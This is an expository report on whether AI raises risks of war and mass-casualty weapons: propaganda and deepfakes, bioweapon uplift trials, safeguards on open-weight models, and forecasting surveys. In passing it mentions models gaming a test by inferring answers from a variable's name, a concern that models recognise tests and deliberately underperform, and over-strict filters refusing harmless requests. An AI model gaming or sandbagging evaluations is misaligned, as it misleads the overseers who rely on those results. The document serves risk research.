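Wartime propaganda is usually much shorter than a conversation, so an earlier experiment is closer to it. In *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Goldstein, Chao and colleagues took articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, an early language model, write its own versions. They tested both versions on more than 8,000 Americans. About 24 per cent of people who read nothing agreed with an article's main claim, compared with 47 per cent of those who read the original and 44 per cent of those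 who read GPT-3's version. Even an early model nearly matched professional propagandists, at almost no cost. Newer models probably write better, but the human originals alone nearly doubled agreement.

Video may not make false information more convincing. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, found that deepfakes of invented political scandals deceived Americans no more often than the same stories told in text or audio.

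AI can also weaken people's false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Participants' belief in their chosen theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

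The participants in these conversations were calm volunteers who gave the model several minutes of attention. A frightened person in Lahore or Jammu whose phone is full of videos of explosions might not be as calm or as willing to engage. Some people did ask chatbots for help in May 2025, with poor results. AFP reported that Grok, the chatbot on X, mistook old footage of Khartoum's airport for a missile strike on Pakistan's Nur Khan air base. A model can correct a well-documented conspiracy theory because its training data contain the answer, but nobody has yet written an accurate account of an explosion that happened an hour ago.

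### Would it have happened without AI?

Sceptics argue that AI changes little because false information has always been plentiful. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) point out in *Misinformation Reloaded?* that misinformation is a small part of what most people read, and that those who consume a lot of it do so because it fits what they believe. They argue that making more of it, or making it look better, would therefore add little to its influence.

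The conflict of May 2025 fits this argument. Old footage was the most common kind of fake, and the most alarming nuclear rumour involved no known use of AI. Pratik Sinha, a co-founder of Alt News, told Article 14 that the amount of disinformation was comparable to that in the 2019 crisis, when generative AI was far less capable and hardly anyone used it. News channels broadcast claims with little checking because their viewers wanted to hear of victories.

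The Iranian wars fit this pattern less well. AI fakes made up about a fifth of the misinformation in June 2025, and their volume in the 2026 war was apparently unprecedented. But much of the misinformation that year was still older footage, according to Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*. Nobody has published a comparable percentage for 2026, so it isn't clear whether AI fakes replaced older kinds of misinformation or added to them.

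The sceptics' argument is weakest against forged statements attributed to named people. Mislabelled footage of Gaza can suggest that a city is burning, but it can't show a Pakistani general admitting defeat. That fake admission got into major newspapers because it seemed to come from an official source, which journalists are trained to trust. Forged documents such as the radiation letter have long been used in a similar way, but a faked voice and face are harder to dismiss than a letter with spelling mistakes. In a nuclear crisis, one believable fake announcement by an enemy leader could do more damage than many fake pictures of ruined stadiums.

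### Whether a falsehood has changed a military decision

There is no public evidence that an AI-made fake determined a military decision in any of these conflicts. Many writers on the 2025 conflict nonetheless assume that online falsehoods drove it. Khan, Raj and Khan write that they contributed to escalation, and Nighat Dad, who founded the Digital Rights Foundation, said in an article carried by RNZ (2025) that misinformation is "helping win wars". Neither cites an order that a general or minister gave because of a falsehood.

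The Karachi story comes closest to an example. On 8 May Indian media falsely reported a naval attack on the port. On the morning of 10 May, according to an Indian journalist cited by Clary, a Pakistani general raised fears of an imminent attack on it. The false reports could have added to that fear, but Indian warships manoeuvring at sea were reason enough for concern, and Pakistani officers could see that the port was intact. According to CNN, American alarm on 9 May came from intelligence. The 2016 tweet is not known to have led to any movement of forces.

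False information has changed military decisions when it reached leaders through channels they trusted. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a defector code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and the American secretary of state presented them to the UN Security Council as fact. The invasion had other causes, but this lie had much more influence than any deepfake has had, because intelligence agencies passed it on. An AI fake would probably be most dangerous if an analyst mistook it for an intercepted call or a captured video and included it in an intelligence report.

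Evidence of such a case might take decades to appear. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 became public only in the 1990s, and neither India nor Pakistan has released the records of its decisions in May 2025.

False beliefs may even have helped to end that conflict. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) includes face-saving narratives in its account of how the two sides de-escalated. Each side told its public that it had won. Pakistan claimed heavy damage to Indian air bases, but Clary found almost no evidence of it. He thinks Pakistan's generals may have agreed to stop partly because they felt they had restored deterrence, at a time when they could hardly have known how little their missiles had hit.

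## Trials of whether AI helps people make weapons of mass destruction

A group that wants to cause mass deaths itself, rather than provoke a government into causing them, has to make or steal a weapon. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and members willing to kill, yet its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone. It killed people with nerve agents instead. In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) took this as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is much harder than many people had claimed.

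### What stopped Aum Shinrikyo

The sect Aum Shinrikyo set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, it made large amounts of botulinum toxin and sprayed it near American bases, the Imperial Palace and the Japanese parliament, but the toxin was harmless and nobody noticed. In 1993 the sect released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died, and residents complained of the smell. Geneticists later identified the bacteria as a strain used in animal vaccines. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016).

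*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) is the most detailed study of the sect's weapons. According to NTI, it draws on interviews with key members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, said that biology takes "a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

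Aum's record helps to separate four barriers that a would-be attacker faces.

| Barrier | Aum's position | What a language model might change |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Trained scientists who could read the literature | Explains papers and answers questions at once |
| Hands-on skill | Enough for sarin, not for an effective biological weapon | Suggests why an experiment failed |
| Materials | Ingredients for sarin, but a harmless strain of anthrax | Little, because someone still has to get them |
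| Organisation | Money and obedient staff, but a hurried final attack | Helps to plan and divide up the work |

The experience of one sect in the 1990s is weak evidence of how hard biological weapons are to make, but NTI points out that there are very few other cases to study.

### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and give them the same harmless or simulated task. Both groups can search the internet, but only one can use AI. Random assignment makes the groups similar in ability, so a large difference in their results probably comes from the AI. Both groups get internet access because a model that only repeats what a search would find adds little to the danger. If 20 per cent of people succeed with AI and 10 per cent without it, the uplift is twofold.

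Researchers can score answers to questions, a written plan or the result of laboratory work. These measures can give different results because they test different barriers to making a weapon. A plan that a judge rates highly may still fail in the laboratory. A novice may not notice that a model's answer is wrong, or may not know what to ask next. Laboratory work fails if any essential step fails, so a model that helps with nine steps out of ten may not change the final result.

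For the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model, and had the plans scored. RAND concluded that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk. Walsh (2024) objected that an exercise with only 15 groups could not settle the matter. The result is now mainly of historical interest because those models were far weaker than today's.

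Anthropic got a more worrying result in a small planning trial in 2025. People who used Claude Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about two and a half times as high as plans by people with only the internet. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concluded that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift. Anthropic then switched on stricter protections, which it describes as a precaution because it could no longer be confident that the model would not help people with a basic scientific education. The trial scored the written plans but did not test whether people could carry them out.

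### Virology questions

Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, and they exclude openly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory scenario, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. An answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one, so someone guessing on a question with five statements would be right about once in 32 tries.

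According to a summary by OpenAI, the 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1 per cent. The best model in 2025, OpenAI's o3, scored 43.8 per cent. The virologists answered questions in their own specialities, so they and the models did not take quite the same test. OpenAI uses 350 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full test of 279 and uses only those that need no images.

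A model can score highly on a test without a novice being able to get the same answers out of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested whether novices could. On the VCT, they scored 27.7 per cent with language models and 5.1 per cent with the internet alone. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3 and 10.4 per cent. Across all the tasks, accuracy rose from about 5 to over 17 per cent, a factor of roughly three and a half. The headline figure of 4.16 times is higher because it is a ratio of odds (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

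That is a large effect, and novices with a model did better on the VCT than the average virologist without one. But every task took place on a computer. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

From June to August 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of hands-on laboratory work, at a laboratory in Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier laboratory studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. The trial had 153 participants with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who could each attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading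 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters turned off.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to choose. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples from both groups, so the staff who assessed them did not know who had used AI.

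The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it would otherwise be.

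On individual tasks, however, people with AI had higher success rates in four of the five. The difference was clearest in growing human cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. People with AI also finished that task about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues pooled the data in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

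| Test of novices | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Human pathogen questions | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The laboratory work was much harder than the organisers had expected. They had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and outside forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. It is good evidence against the huge effect that the models' exam scores might suggest, but it can't show that AI was useless.

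Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, the people with AI lost some confidence in AI, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices can't easily recognise bad advice, and that text is a poor way to learn skills that a video can demonstrate. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, attribute more of the problem to the models. Their organisation, SecureBio, is a non-profit that studies biological risks. It worked with RAND to review participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks, concentrating on one task in which people had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting lab work.

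In the original figures, 56 people with AI appeared to have made the right choice, and only 12 of them (21 per cent) then succeeded. But many had asked for several pieces and used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method, so the success rate in the laboratory might have been as high as 41 per cent. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

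This weakens the argument that poor laboratory technique explains the trial's result, but it doesn't show that newer models would reverse it. The people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful in the laboratory. Even with perfect advice, most of them would have failed that task. The trial also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find.

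In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that inexperience does little to prevent biological misuse, because the simplest route needs only basic laboratory skills. Active Site's results fit only part of this argument. More than half of novices learned to grow cells without AI, but very few could complete the whole sequence.

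### Models released in late 2026

OpenAI uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering cycle without human involvement. Fortune (2025) reported that in June 2025 the company expected some successors of o3 to reach High. By 2026 OpenAI was treating even the smaller members of its GPT-5.6 family as High, though it acknowledged that further laboratory trials might change that judgement.

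GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, scored 57.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the highest score SecureBio had seen at the time. OpenAI tested it for what the company calls Critical ability by asking it to predict the results of unpublished experiments, including one on bat coronaviruses. The model scored 0.42, about the same as its predecessor and below the threshold of 0.75. OpenAI based the threshold partly on a survey of 14 outside experts and admits that setting one is difficult. The company also retired an older test after some versions of the model inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one right answer.

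GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) puts its VCT score at about 61 per cent, compared with 21.6 per cent for experts. The model's results on other biology tests were mixed, with no sudden jump in ability. OpenAI rated it High but not Critical for biology and chemistry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thinks this rating is probably right but worries that models may recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

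Two pandemic experts also tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes their verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". The panel was small, and the experts used deliberately simple prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, so an expert asking better questions might get more from the model.

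Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5 as able to help people make known weapons. The company judged that the model did not reach the next threshold, which covers new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thinks that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The form of a test affects how capable a model looks. In the tests of the GPT-5.6 family, when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the best model scored 84.1 per cent on multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, above the experts' 80 per cent. The open questions, about errors in laboratory protocols, gave no list of answers to choose from, and an attacker in a laboratory wouldn't have one either. The best score on these was 43.5 per cent, below the 54 per cent that a strong expert would get.

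In all these late-2026 results, models answered questions, ran software or worked in simulation. The results do not update the findings of the Active Site trial, because no comparable published study has had novices use these models in a laboratory.

### Chemical weapons

MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), a Japanese article on AI and biological weapons, recounts an experiment in which researchers reversed the aim of a drug-design program and generated computer designs for 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. A group that wanted a chemical weapon wouldn't need a new molecule, since sarin has been known since the 1930s. It would still have to get the ingredients, make the chemical without poisoning itself and spread it.

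Danzig's comparison suggests that written advice could matter more for chemistry than for biology, because a trained chemist is closer to having all the necessary skills. There is much less evidence on chemistry, however. OpenAI concentrates on biology because the possible harm is greater, and also uses its biology tests to judge chemical risk. A nerve agent does not spread from person to person, so a chemical attack by a small group would probably kill far fewer people than a successful biological one.

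### Nuclear weapons

Aum also wanted a nuclear weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo's Nuclear and Chemical Weapons Development Efforts* (Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith, 2016) studies both programmes as engineering projects. The sect bought land in Western Australia, where it hoped to mine uranium, but it never came close to building a bomb.

The uranium would not have been enough, because less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and separating it takes an industrial plant that is expensive to build and hard to hide. Plutonium, the alternative, is made in reactors. A language model can explain the physics, much of which has been public for decades, but it can't provide the plant or the material. A terrorist group would have to steal or buy the material, and guards and inspections protect against both, whatever software the group has.

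Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the American nuclear stockpile, nonetheless built a filter for nuclear questions in 2025. The agency's experts described signs that distinguish a dangerous request from ordinary talk about nuclear power, medicine or policy. Because the NNSA could not share its secret tests and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations, the company trained and tested the filter on artificial conversations. The filter sorted about 96 per cent of them correctly.

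When fighting in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons in 2025, the filter wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. Anthropic dealt with these errors by looking at flagged conversations in groups. As with missile warnings, real cases are so rare that most alarms will probably be false, even with a good filter.

### Safeguards and models that anyone can download

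OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, blocks harmful exchanges with separate software, and bans users who keep trying. It assumes an attacker would need repeated help with many problems, so one answer that slips through matters less than sustained access. In its tests of the models' refusals alone, the share of unsafe answers to the most serious biological requests fell from 5.7 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. The share of harmless questions they refused rose from 1.1 to 2.2 per cent.

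Anthropic releases the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, which is for general use, has safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk biology tasks, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it admitted that the filters were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. OpenAI also limits who can use its specialised biology model, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Google DeepMind's safety framework has a similar threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction.

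Layers of safeguards help only if they don't all fail together. One of SecureBio's tests asks a model for help getting dangerous DNA orders past suppliers' checks. With the blocking software switched off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 per cent of these requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this four days after getting access, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every time. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the second layer worked as intended, but OpenAI might not have noticed the weakness in the first without an outside tester.

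Most of these protections disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical settings that let anyone run it on their own computers. The developer can't then monitor conversations, ban users or recall the model, and users can retrain it to stop refusing. A model can keep its abilities after its refusals are removed. For example, the version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on the same test about DNA checks.

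Before releasing a downloadable model, a developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, though a determined user may be able to add it later. The developer can also test how dangerous the model could become. OpenAI did this before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its staff retrained a copy to be as dangerous in biology as they could make it and concluded that it stayed below the company's High threshold. A downloadable model as capable as those OpenAI now rates High would fail the same test. The leading laboratories' safeguards therefore delay the danger, and the length of the delay depends on how soon someone publishes a model of similar ability.

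### How serious uplift already is

People who disagree about uplift often have different attackers in mind. The trials mostly recruit novices, but Aum Shinrikyo employed trained scientists. Experts may gain more than novices because they can recognise a bad answer. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model gave experts meaningful help with tasks that have both good and harmful uses, although it still needed human input because its judgement was poor.

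The five cases that alarmed Anthropic in September 2026 also involved scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, says they had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them voluntarily, and Gounder worries that no law required it to. Such research can also have a peaceful purpose, so the cases are better evidence that trained people seek this help than that anyone was building a weapon.

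They may also mean different things by "serious". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 20 per cent chance of overcoming the knowledge barrier, 10 per cent for skill, 20 per cent for materials and 10 per cent for organisation. Its chance of overcoming all four is 4 in 10,000. If AI raises the first figure to 80 per cent and multiplies the second by 1.4, Active Site's estimate for a typical task, the group's overall chance rises more than fivefold, to about 22 in 10,000, but it would still fail more than 99 per cent of the time. Someone who fears a pandemic will care about the increase, while someone judging whether a particular sect is likely to succeed will point to the barriers that remain.

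The evidence still favours the view that practical barriers are the main obstacle for novices. Most novices in the trial failed even with a fully equipped laboratory and the best models of mid-2025, and an attacker would not start with such a laboratory. The main reason for doubt is that the trial's models made mistakes that newer ones avoid. It is much more plausible that AI already gives serious help to trained, well-funded groups, and Anthropic believes this of its own model without safeguards. No published trial has tested trained people doing laboratory work with the models of late 2026, although a sect like Aum would be more likely to recruit such people than to rely on undergraduates.

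## Forecasts of how likely each kind of catastrophe is

A laboratory trial can measure how much AI helps a novice grow a virus, but not how likely anyone is to start an epidemic. There are too few past cases to calculate that likelihood, so researchers ask people for estimates. Most of the large surveys come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares the forecasts of specialists with those of "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier contests to predict world events.

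### Running and scoring a survey

For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 specialists on nuclear weapons and 41 superforecasters between March and August 2024. Participants explained their answers in writing and spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires. The main question defined a catastrophe as nuclear weapons killing more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. Without such a definition, people who agree about the danger could give different numbers because they imagine different wars. The paper mostly reports medians, or middle answers, because a few people who answer 90 per cent can raise an average.

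A common way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gave 80 per cent to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30 per cent scores a much worse 0.49. Over hundreds of questions about elections or prices, these scores distinguish good forecasters from poor ones.

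Scoring forecasts against outcomes hardly works for nuclear war. The specialists' median forecast was 5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 1 per cent. If no such war happens by 2045, those forecasts will score 0.0025 and 0.0001, both close to perfect. Someone who now thinks the two groups equally likely to be right should then favour the superforecasters by only 51 to 49. In a 2005 survey, the median forecast of 79 security specialists was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None happened, but that is only weak evidence against the forecast, which implied an 80 per cent chance of no attack.

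As a stopgap, Williams and colleagues had participants predict the median specialist's answer, which the researchers could check immediately. But this rewards people for knowing what specialists think, and it helps only if the specialists are right.

Even skilled forecasters can disagree widely. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) cites eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the risk of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion. In 2024, Carnegie held three workshops where 36 forecasters and specialists estimated how crises that began with 25 deaths might escalate. They also disagreed widely, mostly about how escalation works, including whether anyone could control it after the first nuclear use.

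Governments still act on such numbers. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence estimated in autumn 2022 that there was a 50 per cent chance Putin would order tactical nuclear strikes if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. That fear apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow.

### The 2022 tournament

The institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. For a nuclear catastrophe by 2100, the median forecast was 8 per cent among 12 nuclear specialists and 4 per cent among 88 superforecasters. The gap was much wider for AI, where the median was 12 per cent among specialists and about 2 per cent among superforecasters. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* explains that the organisers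 asked about pathogens separately, and did not ask for written reasons, because they feared that discussion might generate dangerous ideas.

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. Specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

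Both groups badly underestimated how fast AI would progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, but superforecasters had given only a 2.3 per cent chance of this happening by then, and specialists 8.6 per cent. This is a reason to distrust low estimates of AI risk that assume slow progress, but not to adopt the specialists' figures, because people's accuracy on the short-term questions had no clear relation to their views on long-term risks.

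### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

Estimates in the nuclear study varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the specialists put the risk at 18.5 per cent or more, and another quarter put it at 1 per cent or less. The middle half of superforecasters' estimates ranged from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. Among 401 members of the public, the median was 10 per cent.

Participants also estimated the chance of various events before 2030 and how far each would change their forecast of a catastrophe.

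| Event before 2030 | Chance: specialists | Chance: superforecasters | Effect on risk: specialists | Effect on risk: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States | 5% | 1.8% | × 3.1 | × 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | × 2.3 | × 1.9 |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan | 20% | 6.5% | × 1.4 | No change |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% | × 1.5 | × 1.2 |
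| A group that is not a state acquires one | 1% | 0.3% | × 2 | × 1.8 |
| A state launches in the false belief that it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% | × 3 | × 3 |

"Fighting" here means more than 500 deaths in a calendar year, so the four-day conflict in May 2025 would not have counted by itself. The median participant also thought that a terrorist attack in India that killed at least 30 people and was blamed on Pakistan would not change the risk of catastrophe. The Pahalgam attack killed slightly fewer people and led to air strikes, so that forecast now seems to understate the risk, although the conflict stayed conventional.

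The groups differed most over launches by mistake, which specialists thought 13 times as likely as superforecasters did. Specialists may know the record of false alarms better, or they may give it too much weight because they have studied it for years.

Specialists gave a median probability of 15 per cent that the rivalry between India and Pakistan would be to blame if a catastrophe happened. The figure was the same whether or not they had chosen South Asia as their subject. India and Pakistan hold under 4 per cent of the world's usable warheads, so specialists clearly thought the conflict was more dangerous than the size of the arsenals suggests. They still gave higher probabilities to Russia and NATO and to the Korean Peninsula, two rivalries in which religion matters much less.

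The sample was mostly from universities and think tanks. Pakistan was the second most common country of birth among the specialists, after the United States, but very few came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

### How much AI adds to nuclear risk

No published survey seems to have asked this directly. The closest question, in the same study, was about a possible agreement among the five recognised nuclear powers to jointly assess the risks of using AI in nuclear command and stop using high-risk models there. The median specialist thought this would cut the risk of a catastrophe by 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster by 7 per cent. The two groups expected a secure crisis hotline among all nuclear states to cut it by 25 and 15 per cent respectively.

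AI's share of nuclear risk could be more or less than the 20 per cent reduction forecast for the agreement. It could be more because the agreement would leave out India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and would do nothing about deepfakes, drones or conventional targeting. It could be less because the agreement might also reduce dangers other than AI, since governments would have to talk to each other about their command systems. The median participant thought that missile submarines becoming easier to detect, one of the best-known technical worries, would make no difference to the risk.

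In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape*, Wehsener, Walker and colleagues (2022) asked professional forecasters whether the United States and China would make a neural network an essential part of their nuclear command systems by 2028. The median forecasts were 20 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China. They look low only because the question also required public evidence by 2038. One forecaster gave China a 70 per cent chance of doing it but only a 15 per cent chance of anyone finding out, or about 10 per cent for both together.

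### A man-made epidemic

In July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute released *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study in which 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate for the year 2028 was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent when they assumed that AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

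Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025.

Specialists estimated that safeguards would reverse most of the increase in risk. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against users who try to get round the safeguards, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Participants had to assume that these measures were in place, so the lower figure doesn't account for a dangerous model that anyone can download.

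Read literally, the study implies that the risk has been five times higher since o3, but a later survey casts doubt on that. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity specialists and virologists after o3 had matched virologists' test scores. The median for 2028 was again 0.3 per cent, even though damage of $1 trillion would now also count. The samples differed, but people seem to have worried more about the test result when it was hypothetical than after it happened. The middle half of answers ran from 0.005 to 1 per cent, a 200-fold range.

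These forecasters then learned the results of Active Site's laboratory trial, in which AI had helped novices less than most of the forecasters expected. The virologists' forecasts had been the least accurate, though the groups were too small to show that virologists are generally worse at such forecasts. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. The median would rise to 0.7 per cent if a new trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

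### The 2026 estimates for AI

The Forecasting Research Institute also regularly surveys a panel of AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, its survey of May and June 2026 used the tournament's threshold of a tenth of humanity. The specialists answered for two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

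| Specialists' median chance | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI-related catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median forecast for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15 per cent if progress is rapid. Specialists attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid-progress scenario and 30 per cent in the slow-progress scenario.

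Those shares depend on what people count as AI-related. Some participants thought AI would soon be involved in every path to catastrophe, while others treated the older dangers as separate. If an AI system passed on a false alarm and two hostile governments then destroyed each other, the two groups could agree on what happened but disagree on whether to count it as an AI-related catastrophe.

### Converting one figure into another

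A 5 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe over about 21 years cannot be compared directly with a 0.3 per cent chance of a man-made epidemic in one year. The first figure is about 17 times the second, but this partly reflects the longer period, because small yearly risks add up. Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* gives the example of a traveller who has a 1 in 100 chance of a long delay on each flight, and therefore a 63 per cent chance of at least one long delay over 100 flights.

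If the nuclear risk is the same every year, the conversion is:

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/21) ≈ 0.24 per cent

The epidemic is slightly more likely in any given year, but its forecast covers epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, while the nuclear forecast covers only wars that kill at least 10 million. Comparing them at the same death toll requires an estimate of how often an epidemic that kills 100,000 goes on to kill 10 million. If we assume, for illustration, that this happens 1 time in 10, the yearly risk of the larger epidemic is 0.03 per cent, and the nuclear war is eight times as likely. If AI has raised the yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 to 1.5 per cent, the same assumption makes the nuclear war only 1.6 times as likely as the larger epidemic.

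The same conversion to annual rates shows that the two nuclear surveys don't necessarily conflict. The tournament's specialists gave an 8 per cent chance of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, while the later survey gave 5 per cent for a much smaller war. But the 8 per cent covers a longer period, to 2100, and amounts to only about 0.11 per cent a year.

### Rankings of concern

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* is part of a yearly series that ranks risks by how severe respondents expect them to be over the next two and ten years. In recent editions, misinformation has ranked above armed conflict between states on the two-year list. This does not mean respondents think misinformation is more likely to kill millions. Someone could sensibly rank it first and still fear nuclear war more, because misinformation is certain to do some harm within two years and a nuclear war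 probably won't happen. The rankings also don't show how much more severe one risk is than the next, and they would stay the same if every risk doubled in severity.

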